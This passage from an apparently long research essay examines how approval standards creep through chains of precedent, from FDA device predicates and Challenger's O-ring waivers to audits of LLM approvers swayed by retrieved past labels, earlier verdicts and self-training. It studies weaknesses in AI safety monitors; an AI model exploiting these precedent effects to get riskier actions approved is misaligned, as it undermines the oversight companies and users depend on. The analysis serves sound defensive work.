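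The FDA has since tightened its rules for choosing predicates. Its 2014 guidance rejects split predicates, so a manufacturer can no longer take the intended use from one device and the technology from another. In 2018, the agency reported that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old, and it proposed steering manufacturers towards newer ones. This would keep the standard close to current technology, but it would also put more links between a new device and the start of its chain. Everhart and colleagues found that older predicates were associated with fewer recalls, which does not support the proposal.

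Draft FDA guidance from September 2023, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device*, recommends that manufacturers prefer a predicate that was cleared using well-established test methods, continues to perform as safely as expected, has no unresolved safety problem in its design or use, and has had no design-related recall. These checks would have counted against the early metal hips. But the guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, and none of the checks measures how much a device differs from the first one in its chain.

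In 2019, the FDA introduced a separate option that avoids the chain for certain familiar types of device. Instead of testing its product directly against a predicate, a manufacturer can show that it meets the agency's performance criteria, which stay the same however many devices pass.

### Shuttle launches: O-ring erosion before Challenger

Each space shuttle took off with two solid rocket boosters, which the company Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint and kept hot gas from escaping. The design allowed for no erosion of the rings.

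Engineers found the first erosion after the second flight, in November 1981. Gas had eroded one ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Several later flights showed no erosion. When it recurred in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that it could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. On this basis, NASA and Thiokol decided that erosion was no reason to stop flying. The acceptable depth had gone from zero to 0.090 inches, a limit based on analysis of the damage rather than on the original design.

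In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found that gas had blown past the first ring in two joints. That April, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and never sealed. Gas reached the second ring and damaged it too. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had dealt with the problem. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

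The forecast for Challenger's launch in January 1986 was far colder still. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on January 28, killing all seven people on board.

The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers, concluded in June 1986 that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". The senior officials who approved the launch had not known of the constraint or the six waivers.

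The commission also showed how a poor choice of cases had hidden the danger of cold. In the discussion the night before the launch, people compared only flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. When the undamaged flights are included, the record shows damage on only three of the twenty flights at 66°F or warmer, but on all four colder flights. An approver that retrieves only past approvals, or only past incidents, could miss a pattern for the same reason.

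The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, attacked this logic in an appendix to its report, writing that "erosion was not something from which safety can be inferred." Some officials had said that a ring eroded through a third of its radius had a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

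The shuttle programme's 24 successful flights before Challenger's last launch were weak evidence of safety. If every launch has the same chance *p* of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴. With a one-in-25 chance of disaster, that is about 38%, so 24 safe flights would be unsurprising. Even a risk of 11.7% per flight would produce such a run one time in twenty. Feynman reported that NASA managers put the risk at about one in 100,000, while working engineers gave figures nearer one in 100. The flight record could not have justified the managers' figure, and it was even weaker evidence about the risk of launching in colder weather than any before.

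### Vaughan's disagreement with the simpler story

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers and engineers mostly followed NASA's rules. A waiver, for example, was a recognised procedure with a written justification, not a way of evading a constraint. Vaughan had expected to find something like the usual account, in which managers under pressure to keep to a schedule knowingly broke safety rules, but she rejected it after years of work on the records and interviews.

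Vaughan calls the process the normalization of deviance. When the joint didn't perform as the design predicted, the people responsible for it analysed the departure and officially classified it as an acceptable risk. The next anomaly had to be worse than the accepted ones to count as a warning. The signals look obvious in hindsight because investigators listed them together, but at the time they arrived months apart, among flights with no damage, and each came with a technical explanation.

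The two accounts differ most over the engineers. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol wrote to management in July 1985 that a joint failure could lead to loss of human life, so it is hard to believe that nobody saw the danger. Vaughan replies that Thiokol's engineers, despite their worries, had continued to support flying until the night before the launch. When they objected, they lacked the kind of quantitative proof expected in NASA's engineering culture. Production pressure matters in this account too, but mainly because people had come to see it as part of normal work.

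Vaughan's account explains the long series of approvals better than the simpler story of secret rule-breaking, because it is implausible that so many people broke rules in secret for more than four years. It is less persuasive as an excuse for what happened the night before the launch. Thiokol's engineers had asked NASA to stay within the range of past experience, and managers in effect asked them to prove that leaving it was unsafe, which reversed the usual burden of proof for a launch.

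Thiokol could have ended the series by refusing to certify the boosters, Mulloy by leaving the constraint in place, and senior officials by asking for the history of the joint. NASA did not retain the lesson. Insulating foam struck shuttles on many later flights, and NASA came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem until a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

If Vaughan is right, checking that an approver followed its procedure won't detect boundary creep. Every approval before Challenger's last flight had paperwork and a reason. A reviewer has to compare the latest approval with the original standard, which allowed no erosion of the O-rings.

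### Why the chains ended differently

The New York court continued to consider its original case, *Thomas v. Winchester*. Lawyers on both sides argued over what it had meant, and the judges could replace the rule once its wording no longer fit the cases. An FDA reviewer had to ask whether a device matched its predicate, and had little power to act on doubts about the predicate itself. NASA gradually came to judge shuttle launches against the last safe return instead of the design standard.

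The consequences of a mistake also differed. If *MacPherson* had gone too far, manufacturers would have paid some undeserved damages, and a later court or the legislature could have corrected the rule. Nobody could reverse a launch, and removing a bad hip meant more surgery. Learning through small extensions is therefore easiest to defend where mistakes are minor and reversible, such as when an agent reformats files in a scratch folder. Its benefits don't justify giving an agent the same freedom over production databases.

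An approver that retrieves the most similar past request is more like the FDA's reviewer than the court, because it judges by that request and usually cannot change the policy. If it also counts the absence of complaints as evidence of safety, it moves closer to NASA's practice. After 24 uploads to a contractor with no reported leak, the risk of a leak per upload could still be above 10%, even if somebody would have noticed any leak. NASA recovered most of its boosters and measured the damage, while a company that never checks what its agents sent has only the absence of complaints to go on.

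## Testing how an approver responds to the past cases it is shown

An approver that retrieves similar past requests might copy their decisions, ignore them or react against them. Its developer has to test which it does, because a model may follow its instructions only in part. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that tests this. The audit changes either the facts or the label of a stored case, one at a time, to find out how each affects the next decision.

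Yao and colleagues tried the audit on requests for refunds, warranty repairs and insurance claims, not on agent actions. But in both settings, a model reads a written policy, a request and a few past cases, and answers "approve" or "deny".

### The audit, step by step

1. Find close calls. Put requests to the approver several times without any past cases, and keep those it approves between 25% and 75% of the time.
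2. Write six near-copies of each close call. Change a few facts so that the policy clearly calls for approval in three of them and for denial in the other three.
3. Show the approver the close call beside three near-copies from the same side. Do this with all three labelled "approve", with all three labelled "deny", and with no labels.
4. Put the near-copies into a case store and let the retriever choose which ones to show. Then flip the stored labels and run it again.

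The third step gives two measures. The *label effect* is the approval rate when the past cases are labelled "approve" minus the rate when they are labelled "deny", averaged over both sets of facts. The *facts contrast* is the approval rate when the past cases are unlabelled and deserve approval, minus the rate when they are unlabelled and deserve denial.

In one borderline case, an Airbnb guest requested a refund because the hot water ran out after about ten minutes of showering. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the main model in the study, approved the refund in three of six tries. Yao and colleagues then showed the model three past cases that deserved denial, such as a complaint about a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. The model never approved the guest's request in six tries when those cases were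 labeled "deny", but approved it every time when the same cases were labeled "approve".

An approver might face a close call when a user asks an agent to "share the bug" with a contractor and the agent then requests to copy an error log to the contractor's storage bucket. One near-copy of this case could send the log to a folder that only employees can read, and another could send the contractor a log full of access tokens.

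The first step needs more tries per request than Yao and colleagues used. They wrote 310 candidate requests under nine public policies paraphrased from companies such as Airbnb and Apple and from the US tax agency. They kept the 65 that DeepSeek approved in one, two or three of four tries. They then tested each of the 65 another 34 times, and the model approved only 24 of them between 25% and 75% of the time. A request that a model approves 90% of the time has a 34% chance of passing a four-try screen, but only a 4% chance of passing a 20-try screen. The weak screen made little difference here, because the label effect was similar among the 24 (35 points) and the other 41 (41.5 points).

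The near-copies also need checking. Three people who didn't know the intended answers judged 70 of them from the policy alone, and their consensus matched the intended answer in all 70 cases.

### Labels sway some models and not others

Without any past cases, DeepSeek approved 51.5% of the close calls. The table gives its approval rate beside three past cases.

| Facts of the past cases | Labelled "deny" | No labels | Labelled "approve" |
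|---|---|---|---|
| Call for approval | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Call for denial | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |

Changing the labels on the past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 33.6 points when those cases deserved approval and by 44.6 points when they deserved denial. The label effect, which is the average of these two increases, was 39.1 points, and it was positive under all nine policies. The "deny" labels had the larger effect, lowering the approval rate by about 27 points on average compared with no labels, while "approve" labels raised it by about 12.

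Yao and colleagues tried two instructions telling the model not to trust past decisions, in a run where the label effect started at 39.0 points. Warning it that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide the case reduced the effect to 21.8 points. A blunter order not to rely on recorded decisions reduced it only to 29.1. In a separate test on invented policies, the effect was 37.5 points when the model could reason before answering and 55.1 when it could not. The effect changed little whether the cases arrived in a user's message, the model's own earlier message or a tool's output.

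The label effect depended heavily on how closely the past cases resembled the request. It was 39.6 points when DeepSeek was shown near-copies of the request itself, but only 6.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when it was shown near-copies of a different request under the same policy. This is a problem for an approver with a good retriever, because the retriever selects the most similar cases, and their labels have the most influence.

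The fourth step confirmed this. Yao and colleagues stored all 780 near-copies and used a keyword search to pick three for each request. Flipping every stored label moved DeepSeek's decisions 24.9 points towards the wrong labels. When they removed the request's near-copies from the store, so that the search returned looser matches, the shift was still 15.6 points. They wrote the store's contents for the experiment, so a store of real requests could give larger or smaller effects.

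Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the labels. Yao and colleagues detected no positive label effect in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol, and with one set of near-copies Sol moved slightly away from the labels. The facts of the past cases moved these three models by up to 41 points, so there was room for the labels to move them too, even though the requests were chosen as close calls for DeepSeek and might have been easier for larger models.

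An average effect near zero can hide shifts in individual decisions. With the same set of near-copies, "approve" labels made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20. A developer should check the results for each request before concluding that a model ignores labels.

### The facts of past cases push the other way

The close call fared worse beside cases that clearly deserved approval than beside weak ones. When shown three unlabelled cases with much stronger grounds for a refund, such as a stay with no running water at all, DeepSeek refused the guest with ten minutes of hot water in all six tries. In one of its reasons, it called the problem a minor inconvenience. When shown the three weak complaints without labels, it approved the refund all six times.

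Across all 65 requests, DeepSeek's facts contrast was −23.8 points. The contrast was also negative in all six Claude and GPT models, from −13 to −41 points, including the three where labels had no detectable positive effect. Stored cases therefore still affect an approver's decisions after their labels are removed.

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may learn from the strong cases what the request lacks, and treat the missing feature as important even if the policy doesn't require it. Or the strong cases may simply raise the standard for approval. If the model were learning something useful, we might expect the strong cases to lower approvals mainly for requests that people would deny. But DeepSeek's facts contrast was about −25 points whether the human annotators favoured approval or denial. This is some evidence against useful learning, but the annotators judged only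 40 requests, and a model can also learn the wrong lesson from a comparison.

Past cases can even make a good approver worse. Without them, GPT-6.1 Sol matched the annotators' answer in 94.9% of its decisions. When a search supplied past cases with correct labels, agreement fell by 15.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 19.7 points for Claude Opus 5.5. These decisions were close calls that the policy mostly didn't settle, so the annotators' answer wasn't the only defensible one. Still, a developer should compare an approver's decisions with and without a case store before assuming the store helps.

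### What the two effects do to a chain

In a chain of precedent, each request is a little riskier than the approved case before it. The earlier case's "approve" label makes the approver more likely to approve the new request, while its safer facts make approval less likely. Adding the label effect and the facts contrast shows roughly which is stronger. The table averages each over two sets of near-copies, one with up to five facts changed and one with changes only to facts relevant to the rule that made the request a close call.

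| Model | Label effect | Facts contrast | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +46 | −18 | +28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +30 | −18 | +12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +30 | −25 | +5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +17 | −29 | −12 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3 | −19 | −16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 | −30 | −34 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −6 | −34 | −40 |

A positive sum means that the approver is more likely to approve a close call when it appears beside correct approvals than beside correct denials. The labels have a larger effect than the contrast in DeepSeek, Haiku and Luna, and a smaller one in the other four models. The sum is approximate because the two effects don't simply add. With the first set of near-copies, the sum for DeepSeek is about 15 points, but the measured difference was 7.9 points (40.0% beside correct approvals and 32.1% beside correct denials).

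Even DeepSeek approved fewer close calls when it was shown clear approvals (40.0%) than when it was shown no past cases (51.5%). A store that contains only sound, clear-cut approvals might therefore slow the first steps of a chain.

A mistaken approval has the opposite effect. DeepSeek's approval rate rose to 76.7% when it was shown cases that deserved denial but were labelled "approve". Both effects favour the new request here, because the label sets an example and the request looks mild compared with the bad facts of the earlier cases. An approver that has let an agent send out a log full of access tokens may be more likely to allow a log with a few customer names. The contrast makes approval less likely only when a request is riskier than the stored cases, and makes it more likely when the request is safer than the worst approval in the store.

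Recorded denials don't reliably stop creep either. In the numerical model of creep, a firm denial stopped the boundary from moving because the approver copied the nearest decision. DeepSeek behaves somewhat like that: correct denials lowered its approval rate from 51.5% to 32.1%. But a model that is little affected by labels may respond mainly to the denied case being worse than the new request. In five of the six Claude and GPT models, at least one set of near-copies that deserved denial raised approvals when shown without labels. For Opus or Sol, then, a record of many well-founded denials might make borderline requests *more* likely to pass. A company that changes its approver's model should repeat the audit, even if the new model comes from the same family.

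The audit tests one decision at a time, so these conclusions about chains are inferences. Yao and colleagues never reused a model's approval as the precedent for the next request. Their past cases were also clearly good or clearly bad, while the links of a real chain are mostly borderline. A guess for these untested borderline cases is the midpoint between DeepSeek's 40.0% and 76.7%, about 58%. That is slightly above its rate without past cases, which would suggest a weak outward pull.

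A developer can extend the audit to test a chain directly by writing ten versions of an agent action, each slightly riskier than the last, running from a clear approval to a clear denial. The developer submits them in order and stores each approval as a precedent for the next, then repeats the series with a store that contains only the first approval. If the approver consistently approves riskier versions in the first run than in the second, over many series, its own precedents are widening what it permits. Anthropic found that its classifier sometimes took approval of one action as consent to a similar one, which is a reason to run this test on real commands as well as refunds.

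### Earlier verdicts on the same request

An approver may also see a previous verdict on the same request it is judging, for instance when an agent resubmits an action or a developer asks for a second check. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such verdicts influence models that grade text. Anchoring here is the psychological term for the pull of an earlier number, and is unrelated to an anchor in the sense of a fixed limit.

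Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt included a note that the text was a revision and had previously received a failing score, which was chosen at random. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the note was included. The share of texts that passed fell by 22.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14.4 points for GPT-4.1, both now old models. The presence of a previous score seemed to matter more than its exact value. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one text, a previous score of 1.0 had about the same effect as one of 3.9.

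Every previous score in that experiment was a fail, so it can't show whether an earlier pass makes another pass more likely. A second experiment comes closer to testing this, because its earlier verdicts could be wrong in either direction. It used 441 items from a company's system for checking whether messaging campaigns followed the rules. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 items that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them when it couldn't see the old label and 11.3% when it could.

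Kapetanovic and colleagues also attached deliberately wrong labels to 219 items that the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1 judged 167 of these correctly without the wrong label, but switched to the wrong label in 17 of those 167 cases (10.2%) when the prompt included it. The prompt also described the check as a repeat attempt, so the label may not account for the whole effect. Even so, a model that reviews old approvals for mistakes should decide each case before it sees the original decision.

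Warnings again gave mixed results. An instruction to disregard previous scores and labels prevented the loss of accuracy on the 219 items but did not reduce the drop on a scored text. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step made that drop larger.

### Earlier verdicts on other requests

Some systems save money by judging many items in one long conversation, where the model can see its previous answers. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, measured how this affected 12 models' answers to yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals. Each model judged an item either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 already answered questions. Depending on the conversation, those earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

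Across 84,088 calls, seeing earlier judgments changed the model's most common answer in 15.3% of comparisons, though a few of those answers might have changed on a rerun anyway. The average shift was more than twice as large for items the model was already very unsure about. Five earlier judgments had about as much effect as fifty, so keeping a session short offers little protection. In two small models, replacing the earlier judgments with trivia questions made the shift much smaller, which suggests that the judgments cause most of it.

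Temkit found that mostly-"no" histories moved answers 1.52 times as far as mostly-"yes" ones. The paper concludes that history makes "no" about five points more likely on average, and that even a balanced history has this effect. That direction is doubtful, because by the paper's own formula, the negative scores for mostly-"no" and balanced histories mean that "no" became less common. In a closer test of two small models on code, every history tried, including the mostly-"no" ones, raised the probability of "yes". A developer should measure the direction on the approver in question, because it is dangerous for an approver to grow more lenient over a session but only a nuisance if it grows stricter.

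Temkit wrote those histories in advance. In a further test, three models built up their own by judging 21 items in a row, ordered from clearly good to clearly bad. "No" answers became steadily more common, but correct judgments would have produced much the same rise. The trend did not appear when good and bad items alternated.

The surest fix is to judge every request in a new conversation, as Temkit recommends for decisions with serious consequences. This costs more, and it doesn't help if the approver retrieves old cases and shows them to the model.

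### How people respond to earlier decisions

People also sometimes follow an earlier decision and sometimes go against it. In Corner and colleagues' experiment on protected places in Finland, one nearby approval led most participants to approve a borderline place. The researchers explain this as a feedback loop in which each classification changes the category. If someone calls a 10 kg dog underweight, a 10.5 kg dog seems underweight too. Knowing only that a 5 kg dog is underweight and a 15 kg dog is overweight gives much less reason to think so. DeepSeek's response to the labels of near-copies looks similar.

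US asylum judges do the reverse. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) analysed 150,357 decisions by 357 judges. A judge was 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if the previous decision had been a grant. The gap grew to 3.3 points among judges who didn't grant or deny nearly everything, when the two cases fell on the same day and had both been started by the applicant or both by the government. The chance of a grant was 5.5 points lower after two consecutive grants than after two consecutive denials, a large difference when judges granted only 29% of applications overall. Courts assign these cases to judges at random and judges take them in order, so runs of strong or weak applications are unlikely to explain the pattern.

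The reversal was about three times as large when both applicants had the same nationality, whereas in the Finnish experiment a more similar case made people more likely to repeat the decision. This may be because the Finnish participants needed the earlier case to work out what a vague rule meant, while an asylum judge doesn't need the previous applicant's file for that. If so, an approver with a case store is more like the participants, and one that works through a queue in a single conversation is more like the judge.

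The judges' behaviour resembles the facts contrast in language models, but probably has a different cause. Chen and colleagues think the judges mainly suffer from the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a streak is due to end. Once they controlled for the previous decision, the apparent strength of the previous case had no further effect, although they couldn't rule out a contrast between cases. In the models, the facts of earlier cases pushed decisions away, while the labels, where they had any clear effect, mostly pulled decisions towards the same label.

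People's standards can also shift with the overall mix of cases. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed participants 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. The change persisted when the researchers warned participants about it, told them to be consistent and paid them for consistency.

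In another of their experiments, participants played members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones, which is the opposite of boundary creep. Levari and colleagues also tested the reverse change, but only with dots. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer dots blue. If approvers behaved the same way, a rise in dangerous requests would make borderline ones seem acceptable, even without a chain of precedent.

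Later work has found limits to the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast it with a long line of research, mostly on visual search, in which people looking for rare targets become *less* willing to call an ambiguous item a target and miss more targets. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor cite studies in which the concept widened for judgments of women's body size but not men's. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category came to include more extreme examples.

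Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on a similar task. When one category was rare, the network favoured the common one and recognised only 61% of the rare category's members. The network is far simpler than a language model, so this is weak evidence of how an approver would behave. Most requests that reach an approver in ordinary use are harmless. This might make it stricter about borderline requests, like the participants on the ethics board, or cause it to miss more of the dangerous ones, like the network. A developer can test this by giving the approver the same borderline requests after a long run of harmless ones and after a more mixed run.

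## Letting the approver learn from past decisions

In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, the approver stayed the same while the stored cases changed. An approver can also learn from past decisions, by retraining on them or turning them into rules. Learning is attractive because nobody can write down in advance everything an organisation considers acceptable.

*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline whose policy offers compensation if a flight is delayed and the customer asks to change it. An agent that follows this wording literally turns away a customer who only reports the delay, although the airline meant to compensate everyone affected. The wording is easy to fix, but the mistake is hard to notice until it shows up in past decisions.

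### Predicting what a user would permit

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested whether a model can learn one person's preferences. They recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could share with which tools. For each item, participants chose whether to share always, share this once, refuse this once or refuse always. OpenAI's o3-mini model predicted each person's choices from their earlier decisions, some facts about them, and suggestions based on other participants with similar answers.

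The researchers tested it on 7,563 "always" and "never" decisions from 181 of the participants, and it predicted 85.1% correctly. Limiting it to high-confidence predictions raised accuracy to 94.4%, but it then covered just 25.9% of the requests and left the rest to the user.

These participants allowed 69% of the requests, so approving every request would have been 69% accurate. The predictor was 66.9% accurate without any of the person's earlier decisions. Adding decisions from one to four earlier queries raised its accuracy to 77.7%, so most of its useful information came from precedent. With the full history, it still granted 15.2% of the requests that the user had refused.

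Some of the predictor's errors resemble the overextended approvals that Anthropic found. One participant readily shared travel and health data but usually refused to share financial and social data. The predictor got only 49% of this person's decisions right, and Wu and colleagues suspect that it applied the person's habits in one area to the other.

An accurate predictor also copies users' mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time, and a perfect predictor would do the same. The study also doesn't show what happens over time. The researchers split the questions into five groups and predicted each group from the other four, so the predictor never learned from its own output.

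### Telling boundary creep from other changes

An approver that learns is supposed to change, so its developer needs to know which changes are welcome. Let x be the recorded features of a request and y its correct label. P(x) is the mix of requests that agents make, and P(y | x) is the chance that a request with features x deserves each label. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x) over time, although some writers also use the term for a change in P(x) alone.

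The approver's standard is A(x), the chance that it allows a request with features x. The approval rate in the logs is the sum of P(x) × A(x) over all kinds of request, where P(x) is the share of requests with features x. The rate can therefore rise because the standard loosens or because the mix of requests changes. Suppose an approver handles 100 requests a month to copy logs, some to internal folders and some to a contractor.

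| Month | Internal copies allowed | Contractor copies allowed | Total allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting month | 80 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 85 |
| Agents make fewer contractor requests: P(x) changes | 88 of 88 | 3 of 12 | 91 |
| The contractor signs a confidentiality agreement, and the approver takes it into account: P(y \| x) changes, and A(x) follows | 80 of 80 | 11 of 20 | 91 |
| Nothing changes except the approver: A(x) changes | 80 of 80 | 11 of 20 | 91 |

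Only the last row can be boundary creep. A developer can rule out a change in the mix of requests by counting each kind separately. But the last two rows are identical, so no analysis of these logs can distinguish them without someone who knows whether the company changed what it wants.

An approver can also become too lenient without its boundary moving, if the company tightens its rule and the approver keeps applying the old one.

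### When small steps help a classifier

One way to keep a classifier up to date without paying people for new labels is self-training, in which the classifier learns from labels that it produced itself. The current model labels a batch of new, unlabelled examples, and the developer trains the next model to reproduce those labels:

θₜ = the model θ that minimises Σ ℓ(θ(x), ŷₜ₋₁(x)),

where the sum runs over the new examples x, ŷₜ₋₁(x) is the previous model's label for x, and ℓ measures the disagreement. An approver that retrains on its own approvals and denials is doing this.

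Self-training can work well when the data change in small steps. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, trained a classifier to tell male from female students in American yearbook photographs taken between 1905 and 1935. It was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years but only 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised accuracy on them to 77%. Self-training one batch at a time, working forward through the years in between, raised it to 84%.

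They also proved a limit on how much error one round can add. Let D be the old data and D′ the new, and let L be a loss between 0 and 1 that counts wrong answers and also penalises right answers too close to the boundary. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(θ′, D′) ≤ [2 / (1 − ρR)] × L(θ, D) + α* + [4BR + √(2 log(2/δ))] / √n.

Here ρ is the furthest any example moves between batches, 1/R is the target margin between the model's boundary and the examples, and α* is the lowest loss any allowed model could reach on the new data. B limits the size of the examples, and n is their number. After T rounds, the loss is at most β^(T+1) × (α₀ + a term that shrinks as n grows), where α₀ is the starting loss and β = 2 / (1 − ρR).

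Since β is at least 2, this limit grows exponentially, and Kumar and colleagues show that the loss itself can too. In the example they construct, a starting loss of 0.01 can reach 0.5 within 14 rounds, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a less pessimistic limit:

ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT)),

where ε₀ is the starting error and Δ is the average distance between one batch's distribution and the next. The error now grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The theorem assumes that the inputs are bounded, that small changes in the input make only small changes in the model's output and the loss, and that the models are not too complex. The product TΔ is the total distance travelled, so the limit is still loose if many small steps add up to a long journey.

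For an approver, the assumptions matter more than the rates. Kumar and colleagues assume that a simple boundary separates nearly all the examples by a margin at every stage, that no example moves further than that margin in one step, and that the share of examples in each class stays constant. Requests for permission may break all three assumptions. Agents can make requests that fill the gap between safe and dangerous, and the share of dangerous requests can rise.

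Suppose harmless requests cluster around a risk score of 0.2 and dangerous ones around 0.6, and the approver's boundary is halfway between, at 0.4. Both clusters then rise by 0.05 a month. Each month, the approver labels the new requests using the old boundary, then moves the boundary to the midpoint of the two groups. After six months, the clusters are at 0.5 and 0.9, and the boundary is at 0.7.

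If the scores rose only because a new scanner rates every file higher, self-training has adjusted the threshold correctly, and an approver frozen at 0.4 would block all the harmless work. But if agents are now requesting riskier actions and harm still begins at 0.4, the self-trained approver is allowing an entire cluster of harmful actions. The unlabelled requests look the same in both cases, so no method that learns from them alone can distinguish the two, and new labels are needed from someone who knows where harm begins.

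### Replacing the original labels or keeping them

Researchers have studied a similar loop in models that generate text and images. When each new model trains on the previous model's output, quality can gradually decline, which is called model collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that collapse occurs when synthetic data replace the original data, but not when developers add the synthetic data to the original data.

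In a simple model, an approver first estimates its boundary on the risk scale from a batch of cases labelled by people. In each later round, it labels a new batch of the same size around its current boundary and estimates the boundary again from that batch. Each batch adds an independent random error with mean zero and variance v.

- If each batch replaces the last, every error stays in the estimate, and the variance after T rounds is T × v.
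- If the approver keeps every batch, the newest is only 1/T of the data, so its error counts for only 1/T. The variance is v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²), which never exceeds v × π²/6, or about 1.64v.

After 100 rounds, the typical error is ten times its first-round size with replacement, but only about 1.3 times with accumulation.

This is reassuring about random errors, but boundary creep is an error in one direction. Suppose every batch the approver labels itself leans towards approval by a small amount b. With replacement, the boundary moves by (T − 1) × b after T rounds. With accumulation, it moves by b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T), which grows very slowly but has no upper limit. If b is 0.01, replacement takes the boundary from 0.10 to the harmful region at 0.60 in 51 rounds. Accumulation moves it by only 0.04 in 100 rounds and 0.065 in 1,000.

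Accumulation works here because the human labels stay in the data, but ordinary log retention limits can remove them. An approver that retrains daily on the last 30 days of cases loses its human labels after a month. Its boundary then moves by about 2b/31 a day, moving the same 0.50 in a little over two years.

A developer can do better by giving human labels a fixed share w of the weight in every round. The boundary then settles at b × (1 − w)/w above its proper place. With a 20% share and b = 0.01, it settles 0.04 too high. But the people labeling have to apply the original standard, or their labels will be biased in the same direction.

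Later work supports both remedies for generative models. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites several studies in which researchers prevented collapse by accumulating old data or by regularly adding new real data. However, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that a model trained on accumulated data ends up worse than one trained only on real data, because so much of the accumulated data is synthetic.

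These results don't transfer directly to approvers, because a generative model samples from what it has learned, while an approver labels requests that somebody else chose. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also left the study of human-filtered data to future work.

### LiSA: learning from reported mistakes

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes the most careful design for a learning approver among recent proposals. The underlying model allows or refuses each action and is never retrained. Users report some of its mistakes, and a stronger model turns those reports into written rules overnight. The approver receives the relevant rules the next time a similar request arrives.

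LiSA keeps both broad and local rules. Broad rules cover many situations. One allows people in confidential jobs to share general or public information, such as an event schedule. Local rules cover similar cases that have different labels. In one example, it was acceptable to mention that a friend had attended a lecture if the lecture was an ordinary public event, but not if a fringe group had held it. LiSA finds these cases by grouping similar reports and keeping only the groups that contain both labels. For each group, it then writes one rule per label and lists the facts that differ.

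A broad rule based on a single report could easily be wrong, so every broad rule must pass a gate before the approver sees it. LiSA counts the cases that support the rule (s) and those that contradict it (c). If θ is the rule's true accuracy and every value of θ was equally likely beforehand, then θ has the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) given these counts. The gate uses a low quantile of that distribution as a cautious estimate of the rule's accuracy. For example, there is only a 10% chance that θ is below the 10% quantile.

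When nothing contradicts the rule, the quantile at level q is simply q^(1/(1+s)).

| Supporting cases, none against | 10% quantile | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

With no contradictions, a rule with thirty supporting cases passes the gate, but a rule with only one does not. Kim and colleagues require the 5% quantile to be at least 0.55, so a rule needs five supporting cases if it has no contradictions and seven if it has one.

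LiSA also rebuilds its set of rules from all the accumulated reports. It regroups the old and new rules, merges near-duplicates, and checks again for regions with conflicting labels. If it only added new rules to the end of a list, overlapping rules would pile up and the outcome would depend on the order in which reports arrived, as it can in a chain of precedent.

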